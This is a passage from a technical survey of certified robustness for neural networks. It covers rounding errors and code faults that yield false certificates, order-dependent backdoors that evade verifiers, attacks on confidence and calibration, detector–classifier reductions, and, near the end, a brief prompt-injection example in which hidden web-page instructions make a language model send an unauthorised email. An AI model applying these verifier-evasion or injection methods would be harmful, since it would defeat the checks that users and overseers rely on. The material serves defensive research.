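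Jin and colleagues also report attack success rates of up to 21.11% against randomized smoothing, but rounding is probably not the main cause. That rate was for certificates based on 100 noisy copies. With 10,000 copies at the same noise level, it was 4.79%, and using more copies reduces sampling error but not rounding error. The attack also tried 1,000 changes per image and succeeded if any one of them altered the sampled label. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how their results relate to the failure probability that smoothing already allows.

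An attacker who supplies the network can do much more damage. Szász and colleagues hid backdoors in an MNIST network, using a unit whose total depends on the order in which the computer adds its weights. One such unit adds 512 ones, then adds 2²⁴ and subtracts it. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding from left to right gives 512. If the computer starts with 2²⁴, each added 1 rounds away and the total is 0, which activates the backdoor.

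They tested ten verifier configurations on 100 images. All ten missed the 512-ones backdoor and another that responds to a precision different from the verifier's own. The 512-ones backdoor never activated in the eight hardware and software set-ups they tried, but the precision backdoor did, cutting accuracy from 98.11% to 0.11%. With a third backdoor, which every verifier detected, accuracy on the same graphics processor was 98.11% for batches of ten images and 0.11% for one image at a time.

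### Faults in the GloRo code

A certifier can also contain ordinary programming errors. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found three exploitable faults in the published code for GloRo networks, which rely on a global Lipschitz bound.

The most damaging fault was in the estimate of the Lipschitz constant. The code repeatedly multiplies a vector by a layer's weights and rescales it to length 1. To avoid dividing by zero, it adds 10⁻⁹ to the length before dividing, which makes the rescaling wrong when the weights are small. For a layer with a single weight of 10⁻⁵, the vector's length falls to 10⁻¹⁰ in one round. The code then divides by 1.1×10⁻⁹ instead of 10⁻¹⁰, so the rescaled length is 0.09 instead of 1. The final estimate was 9.43×10⁻⁶, below the true constant of 10⁻⁵.

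To exploit this, Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST network with 98.45% accuracy, then repeatedly halved the weights in its second-to-last layer and doubled those in its last. The two changes cancel, so the network was no more robust than before, but the code's estimate of its Lipschitz constant became far too small. At an L2 radius of 1.58, the code reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% on the 10,000 test images. They found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images, so the network was robust on at most 13.2% of the test set.

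Another fault is that the code skips any class whose logit ties with the largest, when it should compare the largest logit with that of every other class. An input that gives all classes equal logits therefore receives a certificate at every radius, although it lies exactly on a decision boundary. An attacker who knows the weights can find such inputs with a gradient search. Rounding causes the remaining fault. With weights near 10⁻³⁸, the estimated Lipschitz constant becomes 0, and the code certifies every output at every radius.

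### Bounding the Lipschitz constant from above

Even without these faults, the code's method of estimating the constant would be unsafe for certification, because the estimate can be too low. The code uses the power method, which starts with a vector v, measures how much the weight matrix M stretches it, replaces v with MᵀMv, and repeats. The true constant is the greatest possible stretch, so a measurement can fall below it but never exceed it. Dividing the margin by an underestimate gives too large a radius. For example, if a matrix stretches one direction by 10 and another by 1, a search that happens to start exactly along the second direction stays there, estimates the constant as 1, and makes the radius ten times too large.

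Tobler and colleagues use Gram iteration instead. It replaces the matrix M with MᵀM, which squares the Lipschitz constant, and repeats this several times. It then computes the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is never below the final matrix's constant. Finally, it takes a further square root for each repetition. The result approaches the true constant from above. The table compares the methods on the running example's coefficient matrix, whose constant is 4.4142, with (1, 1) as the starting vector.

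| Repetitions | Power method | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.123 | 4.690 |
| 1 | 4.409 | 4.432 |
| 2 | 4.4141 | 4.4144 |

The power method and Gram iteration are both accurate after two repetitions, but only Gram iteration gives a valid certificate at every stage. The power method is still suitable for training, because an error in its estimate cannot produce a false guarantee if a sound certifier checks the finished network.

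### A formally verified certifier

Tobler and colleagues wrote their certifier in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks that code meets a mathematical specification. Here, the specification requires every certified output to be robust. Their proof assumes a few standard facts of linear algebra. The certifier calculates with exact fractions, so it makes no rounding errors of its own.

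Bounding the Lipschitz constants, which is done once per network, took 17 minutes for an MNIST network and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 network. Certifying each output then takes about 8 milliseconds. Certified accuracy was only 0.01 and 0.22 percentage points below the GloRo code's figures for the same networks. The bigger limitation is that the certifier handles only fully connected ReLU layers without bias terms. Its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 35.95%, while LipNeXt, whose design it cannot handle, reaches 73.2% at the same radius.

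The specification still assumes that the network computes exactly, without rounding error. Murray, who helped write the certifier, later tested whether this assumption matters. On the three image networks in the first table, he found false certificates only at radii between about 4×10⁻⁸ and 2×10⁻⁶. At the standard radii, his attack found no adversarial example for any certified test image.

Murray then changed the weights as an attacker might. He added a million to the output of every unit in the last hidden layer and subtracted the effect from the logits. These changes almost cancel in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic they make the rounding errors about a million times larger. The altered MNIST network was still 98.33% accurate, and the verified certifier certified 9,549 test images at a radius of 0.3. He found adversarial examples within that radius for 24 of them. On CIFAR-10,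 he found them for 370 images (7.9% of those certified).

### The cost of allowing for rounding

Subtracting a small fixed amount from every radius is not a reliable fix. Jin and colleagues constructed a linear classifier and an input with values so large that the error in the radius reached about 1,000. They recommend interval arithmetic with outward rounding, which rounds the lower end of each interval down and the upper end up. With four digits, for example, 1/3 becomes the range from 0.3333 to 0.3334. The certifier then reports the lower end of the interval for the radius. On random linear classifiers, this cut the success rate of their attack from about 50% to zero.

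Outward rounding accounts for rounding errors in the certifier's calculation, but it may not cover those in the network's. In the 512-ones example, adding from left to right with interval arithmetic gives exactly 512 and misses the possible total of 0. Szász and colleagues prove that the ranges contain the network's real output if the verifier adds in the same order as the network. Many systems vary the order, so the researchers expect soundness in practice to require strong assumptions about the hardware and software.

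Murray's method allows for any order of addition. It certifies the label y at ε only if, for every other class j,

(lead of y over j) − K·ε − E > 0,

where K bounds how fast the exact lead can change, and E bounds the rounding error at the input plus the largest rounding error anywhere within ε. A larger Lipschitz constant could not replace E, because rounding can change the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are.

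This reduced the share of certified images from 95.74% to 95.50% on MNIST and from 46.12% to 18.90% on CIFAR-10. Comparing the network with a 64-bit run of itself tightened E and raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 32.95%. Murray also replaced most of the exact fractions in Gram iteration with 64-bit arithmetic and tracked the rounding errors, which cut the CIFAR-10 running time from 19 hours to 19.5 seconds. A proof checker has verified his theory, but not the Python program that implements it. The theory also excludes some specialised hardware operations, and the method certifies nothing with 16-bit numbers.

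Jia and Rinard suggest restricting weights and internal values to multiples of fixed steps. If the steps are large enough, rounding to the nearest multiple removes the numerical error, so the verifier and the running network agree exactly. However, researchers know less about training such networks to be robust.

### Why certificates are still worth having

Murray's results suggest that rounding is a minor threat at the usual radii when the network comes from a trusted source. For a network downloaded from a stranger, a certifier that accounts for rounding is worth using, even though it certifies fewer images. Programming errors like those in the GloRo code are serious, but developers can correct them, and a formal proof can rule them out.

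A sound certificate rules out every successful change within its radius, including those from attacks that nobody has invented yet. Tests with attacks cannot provide this assurance. On Murray's CIFAR-10 network, attacks alone would show only that at most 66.6% of the labels were robust. The certificates also show that at least 46.12% were.

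## Outputs other than a single label: confidence, abstention and generated text

The certificates described so far guarantee that the class with the largest logit stays the same. Many systems also use the classifier's confidence, the probability it assigns to its predicted class, to decide whether to act on a prediction or pass it to a person. Other systems can refuse to answer, and language models produce text instead of a label.

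### Attacks that change only the confidence

In the running example, the logits are 4x₁ + x₂, x₁ + 2x₂ and 0, and no L∞ change below 0.5 can alter the label at (1, 1). But an attacker limited to changes of 0.4 can lower the confidence from 0.876 to 0.59 by moving the input to (0.6, 1.4), or raise it to 0.97 by moving the input to (1.4, 0.6). If a lender approves loans automatically only when the confidence is above 0.8, this attacker can prevent automatic approval without changing the label.

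The informal definition of robustness that Brau and colleagues give is broad enough to cover this, because it lets the outcome change within a tolerance. If g(x) is the confidence and τ the tolerance, the requirement is

|g(x + v) − g(x)| ≤ τ for every v with ‖v‖ ≤ ε.

Unlike robustness of the label, this property depends on the scale of the logits. Multiplying them by 10 keeps the confidence between 0.98 and 1 everywhere within the limit of 0.4. The confidence is then very stable but nearly useless, because it is close to 1 for almost all inputs.

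An attacker can do the most damage by making the classifier more confident when it is wrong than when it is right. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) measures this damage for systems that accept only predictions above a confidence threshold. Coverage is the share of inputs the system accepts, and selective risk is the error rate among them. Suppose that 2 of 10 predictions are wrong and the system accepts the 8 most confident. The selective risk is 0% if the wrong predictions have the lowest confidence and 25% if they have the highest, although accuracy is 80% in both cases.

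Their attack changes every pixel by ε in the direction that lowers the confidence of a correct prediction or raises that of a wrong one. If the label changes, the program halves ε and tries again. They attacked EfficientNet-B0, which classifies 77.67% of ImageNet photographs correctly, with full access to its weights and a limit of 0.005, just over one brightness level. Without changing any labels, the attack raised the selective risk, averaged over all coverages, from 6.9% to 55.3%. This is close to the 55.8% that the worst possible ranking would give, with every wrong prediction ahead of every correct one. Ranking the predictions at random would give 22.3%.

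They also tested SelectiveNet, a design with a separate output trained to decide which inputs to reject. On CIFAR-10, one version accepted 77.8% of images, and 0.67% of its accepted predictions were wrong. Under attack, with the same share of images accepted, 8.29% were wrong. The reject option had become practically useless, since the error rate would be 8.30% if the accepted images included every image the network misclassifies (6.46% of all images).

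The attacker must know which predictions are wrong, which is a demanding requirement. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest substituting another accurate model's predictions for the true labels. They add that some attackers don't care whether a prediction is correct. Someone who wants to bankrupt a lender, for example, might raise the confidence of every "approve".

Networks designed to express uncertainty are vulnerable too. *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (2020) tested networks that output a distribution over possible class probabilities. On unaltered data, high certainty was a good sign that a prediction was correct, but this did not hold for any of the models under attacks on the predicted label.

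### Attacks on calibration

A classifier can rank its predictions correctly and still be miscalibrated, so an attacker can also target the match between confidence and accuracy. In *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) changed ImageNet photographs by up to 2/255 without altering any labels, and measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy in percentage points.

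| Attacker's aim | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 3.70 | 9.03 |
| Lower the true class's probability | 47.23 | 11.62 |
| Raise the true class's probability | 1.06 | 7.36 |
| Lower the predicted class's probability | 25.17 | 13.54 |
| Raise the predicted class's probability | 23.72 | 0.91 |

A network that is certain of every prediction has a gap equal to its error rate. Ordinary networks of this design have an error rate of about 24%, which probably explains the 23.72. The same attack nearly removed the adversarially trained network's gap, which suggests this network was underconfident before the attack.

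Adversarial training limited the damage in these experiments, but Galil and El-Yaniv found that it gave little protection against their attack. The two results are compatible because small shifts in confidence can reorder many predictions while barely changing the average gap.

### Certificates for confidence

A verifier's lower bounds on logit differences also give a lower bound on the confidence. With a limit of 0.4 in the running example, class 1 leads class 2 by at least 2 − 4 × 0.4 = 0.4 and class 3 by at least 5 − 5 × 0.4 = 3. Its probability is therefore at least

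1 / (1 + e^(−0.4) + e^(−3)) ≈ 0.58.

The true minimum is 0.59. The bound is slightly lower because no single change brings both leads to their minimum.

Randomized smoothing needs a different method to certify confidence, because its votes don't include the base classifier's confidence. A large certified radius therefore need not mean high confidence. In *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) found very little correlation between certified radius and confidence on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

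They certify the average softmax score over the noisy copies instead. Treating this average, e, as a vote share gives a simple bound. After a change of L2 size R, with noise of standard deviation σ, the average is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(e) − R/σ), where Φ is the Gaussian distribution function from the radius formula. This bound allows for the worst case, in which every copy scores either 0 or 1.

Their better bound uses the whole distribution of scores. Choose thresholds s₁ < … < s_n, let s₀ = 0, and let p_j be a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy scores at least s_j. "Does this copy score at least s_j?" is a yes-or-no question, so the vote-share argument applies to each threshold. Adding the results gives

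average score ≥ sum over j of (s_j − s_(j−1)) · Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_j) − R/σ).

Suppose that all 100,000 noisy copies score 0.55 and that R = σ. The simple bound guarantees an average of at least 0.19. The better bound, with 0.55 as its single threshold, guarantees at least 0.51, even after allowing for sampling error.

Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their certificate does not show that the model is calibrated. Predictions whose confidence is guaranteed to stay above 0.9 may still be right only 60% of the time.

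### Certificates for calibration

Calibration is a property of many predictions together, so a certificate for it has to combine bounds on individual confidences. Emde and colleagues start with predictions whose labels are certified and whose confidences are each guaranteed to lie between l and u. They first bound the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. The score is worst when every correct prediction has its lowest confidence, giving a squared difference of (1 − l)², and every wrong one has its highest, giving u².

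The gap between confidence and accuracy is harder to bound because researchers estimate it by sorting predictions into bins. Suppose the confidence of a correct prediction can range from 0.62 to 0.75 and that of a wrong one from 0.55 to 0.68, with bins 0.1 wide. The Brier score is worst when the confidences are 0.62 and 0.68. Both predictions then fall in the same bin, where the average confidence is 0.65 and the accuracy is 0.5, so the gap is 0.15. Raising the correct prediction's confidence to 0.70 moves it to the next bin. The gaps in the two bins are then 0.30 and 0.68, with an average of 0.49, although the Brier score has improved.

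Finding the worst case therefore means choosing both a bin and a confidence for every prediction. Emde and colleagues write this as a mixed-integer program and solve it approximately, which may miss the largest gap, so the result is not a guaranteed upper bound. For one set of smoothed CIFAR-10 networks, the estimated worst-case gap was 10.90 percentage points at an L2 radius of 0.05 and 56.36 at a radius of 1. Training on inputs chosen to harm calibration reduced the gap at radius 1 to 47.08 points, but such training had only marginal effects on ImageNet.

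Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, propose a cheaper bound for medical image classifiers that requires no retraining. For each bin, they add three numbers:

- the gap between confidence and accuracy on unaltered images;
- an allowance for having a limited number of images;
- the radius R times the steepest slope of the confidence at any image in the bin.

At a radius of 0.1, the bound held in 95% to 99% of bins, depending on the attack, for one network on eight image collections. On three collections whose test images differed from the earlier ones, it held in 23% to 57% of bins.

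A valid certificate would not fail in this way on the data it covers. The slope can be larger near an image than at the image itself, where it can be almost zero if the softmax is saturated. The allowance for limited data covers only sampling error, but an attack can lower accuracy by changing labels. Fillioux and colleagues describe their work as an exploratory first step, and it is more useful as an estimate than a guarantee.

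### Robustness when the classifier may refuse

A classifier that can refuse has an extra output, ⊥, as the GloRo networks do. Let D(x) be either a class or ⊥. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, calls such a classifier a detector. It is robust at an input x with true class y if

D(x) = y, and D(x′) is either y or ⊥ for every x′ within ε of x.

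Under this definition, refusing a changed input counts as a success, but refusing the original counts as an error. Otherwise, a detector that refused everything would be perfectly robust. The definition suits a face-recognition lock that can ask for a password instead. It is less suitable where refusals cause serious problems, because an attacker who alters thousands of legitimate inputs so that the system refuses them does not count as having broken it.

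Refusing inputs near a boundary helps because the attacker has to move an input past the whole refused region to get a wrong label accepted. In the running example, (1, 1) is 0.63 from the boundary in L2. If the detector refuses every input within 0.5 of a boundary, it still accepts (1, 1), but an attacker has to move the point more than 1.13 to get a wrong label accepted. Increasing the refusal distance from 0.5 to almost 0.63 would raise this to almost 1.26, twice the original distance. At 0.63 or more, the detector would refuse (1, 1) itself.

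### From a detector to a classifier

Tramèr proved that this factor of two is the most that refusal can add, if computing time doesn't matter. Given a detector that is robust at distance ε, he builds a classifier that is robust at ε/2:

1. Run the detector on the received input x′. If it returns a class, return that class.
2. If it refuses, search all inputs within ε/2 of x′ for one that the detector accepts, and return its class.
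3. If there is none, return a random class.

Suppose the detector is robust at x up to distance ε, and the attacker has moved x by at most ε/2, to x′. If the detector refuses x′, the search in step 2 always finds an accepted input, because x itself is within ε/2 of x′ and the detector accepts it. The search may find a different input, but that input is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so the detector either gives it the true class or refuses it. The search skips refused inputs, so the classifier returns the true class.

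The same argument appears in the theory of error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

The converse construction turns a classifier that is robust at ε/2 into a detector that refuses an input x′ if the classifier gives a different label to any input within ε/2 of x′. If the detector accepted an x′ at distance ε from x with a wrong label, the classifier would also give that wrong label to the point halfway between x and x′. This is impossible because the halfway point is within ε/2 of x, where the classifier is always right. Tramèr states both results for any measure of distance, but this one needs a halfway point, which always exists under the L2 and L∞ norms.

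Limits on classifiers therefore carry over to detectors at twice the distance. In the earlier model with one robust feature and many weak ones, any classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy had a robust accuracy of at most 19% against changes of 0.06. A detector with 99% ordinary accuracy can do no better against changes of 0.12. (Tramèr's text gives half the distance here, but his theorem implies double.)

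### What the reduction implies for published detectors

The classifier in this proof is impractical because step 2 requires searching a region that contains infinitely many inputs. But the construction needs no extra training data, and Tramèr argues that a lack of data limits robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power. If he is right, a detector that is robust at ε should be about as surprising as a classifier that is robust at ε/2. He acknowledges that nobody knows whether unlimited computing time at prediction would make classifiers more robust.

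He compared the claims for 14 published detectors with the best robust classifiers at half the distance. The claims for twelve of them implied a far more robust classifier than any that existed. One CIFAR-10 detector, for example, had a claimed robust accuracy of at least 75% at an L2 distance of 2.9, while the best classifier had a robust accuracy of 30% at 1.45. Another paper claimed robustness on MNIST at a distance of 8.9, much larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit.

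Most of these papers tested their detectors only against fixed attacks, and stronger attacks later broke many of the detectors. The reduction gives reviewers a reason to doubt the remaining claims before anyone designs a stronger attack, though it does not prove them false.

Certified results fit the factor of two closely. One CIFAR-10 classifier had 39% certified accuracy at an L∞ distance of 4/255, and a separately developed detector had 37% at 8/255. When both distances were doubled, the classifier had 33% and the detector had 32%.

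### Certified detection in 2026

Zhang and colleagues reject inputs with small margins. They define a certified detector as one that rejects every altered input within ε of the original that the classifier labels differently. The definition places no condition on unaltered inputs, so a detector that rejects every input meets it. The false-positive rate, the share of unaltered inputs rejected, therefore matters as much as the guarantee.

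They describe the guarantee as complete only when the network has a known global Lipschitz constant. On one such CIFAR-10 network, their detector refused every successful attack, but it also refused 10.5% of unaltered images at an L2 limit of 0.1, 31.5% at 0.3 and 95% at 1. Refusing every image with a certified radius below the limit would have rejected 22%, 59% and 100% of unaltered images at the same limits. The two rules appear mathematically identical, since both refuse an input if its margin is below √2·L·ε, so the difference probably comes from the constants or settings used.

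For ordinary networks, their local estimates of the constant give only a partial guarantee. On a vision transformer for ImageNet, one detector refused every attacked image at a limit of 0.1 and only 3.6% of unaltered ones, but the formal guarantee covered 63% of the attacks. They also tested attackers who knew about the detector and tried to maximize the wrong class's margin. On ImageNet, at most 2.8% of these attacks both changed the label and avoided refusal. This result is encouraging, but outside the certified cases it doesn't rule out a more successful attack.

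### When some errors cost more

Zhang and Evans train networks to rule out the more harmful changes of label. They express the harm as a cost matrix, in which C_jk is the harm done when an attacker causes an input of class j to be labelled k. If every entry is 0 or 1, the verifier only has to rule out the changes whose entry is 1. In the running example, an attacker with an L∞ limit of 0.7 can change the label at (1, 1) to 2 but not to 3. If only the change from 1 to 3 is harmful, the point is robust at 0.7.

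When label changes have different costs, one way to measure harm is to add up the costs of all the changes that the verifier cannot rule out for each input, then average these sums over the inputs. This can overstate the harm, because an attacker can give an input only one wrong label at a time. Using the largest of these costs for each input, instead of their sum, would be closer to the worst case.

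### Language models have logits but no true label

A language model continues a piece of text. It divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax turns these logits into probabilities for the next token. A program chooses a token, often at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

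Logits, probabilities and margins are therefore still defined at each step. If the program always chose the most probable token, a positive margin at every step would guarantee the same response after a small change to the prompt. But this guarantee would be too strict, since a differently worded response may be just as good, and too weak, since the original response may already be harmful.

Rando and colleagues argue that language models have made adversarial machine learning harder to define, solve and evaluate. Each part of the earlier definition of robustness runs into trouble:

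- **The true label.** A model that answers any request has no single task, and developers aim for qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness, which people judge differently.
- **The perturbation set.** Image researchers limited the size of changes because a large change can turn a cat into a dog, which makes the new label correct. A harmful response is unacceptable whatever the prompt, so there is no similar reason to limit the attacker to small changes.
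- **The loss.** No formula measures harm. Researchers often ask another language model to judge the responses, but that model makes mistakes and may itself be open to attack. A defence that filters responses in much the same way as the judge can score almost perfectly and still miss whatever the judge misses.

It is also harder to measure how much usefulness a language model loses when it is defended. For an image classifier, accuracy on ordinary inputs shows whether the defence has made it less useful. A language model that refuses every request is harmless but has no use, and no single test set can measure how much usefulness is lost under a more moderate defence.

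### Could the problem be easier?

Rando and colleagues discuss several opposing views, and one of them challenges their argument about definitions directly. An image classifier has to answer "cat" for cats and only for cats, so its correct output depends on the input. A language model could instead have a fixed set H of responses that it must never give. If G(x) is its response to the prompt x, the requirement is simply

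G(x) is not in H, for every x.

This requirement does not depend on a true label or a perturbation set. When the program chooses tokens at random, the requirement becomes a limit on the probability of a response in H. The limit has to be very low for a widely used model. If each response has a one in 1,000 probability of being in H, the chance of at least one such response in 1,000 independent attempts is 63%.

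Rando and colleagues reply that the same knowledge can take many forms, so it is hard to define H or to check that a model never produces anything in it. This argument is convincing for harmful information in general, but much weaker where a program can check the outcome. In a prompt injection, for instance, someone hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page, to make it take an action its user did not authorise. If that action is sending an email, a program can check whether the model sent it. Rando and colleagues agree that success is often clear in such cases, although the attacker's options remain unlimited.

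Another view is that researchers have made the problem harder by choice. They could study limited versions, such as prompts in which an attacker may change only part of a sentence, as they once did with small changes to images. Rando and colleagues largely accept this, since they defend such problems as basic science. They also accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but they see little improvement in the worst case, which is the case that matters for a security claim.

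### Guarantees for text classifiers

The framework fits text well when the output is still a label. Suppose an attacker may replace up to k words of a message, each with a word from a fixed list of substitutes. The perturbation set is then finite but large. A message of 100 words with five substitutes per word has about 20 million versions with exactly three replacements.

If the classifier adds up a contribution from each word, as early spam filters did, a label can be certified without checking every combination of word replacements. Suppose a message exceeds the spam threshold by 2, and the largest reductions available from replacing single words are 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3. Three replacements can lower the score by at most 1.9, so the label is certified for k = 3 replacements. Four can lower it by 2.2, which is enough to get the message past the filter.

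Interval bounds extend this to neural networks. A network represents each word as a list of numbers, so a verifier can compute intervals that contain the numbers for every permitted substitute, then pass those intervals through the layers. Kumar and colleagues cite 2019 research that used interval bounds to verify robustness to such substitutions.

A company could use a certified classifier to screen the requests sent to a language model. If the classifier blocks a request with a certificate for k = 3, it will also block every version with up to three of the listed substitutions. The certificate does not cover requests written from scratch, which users are free to send.
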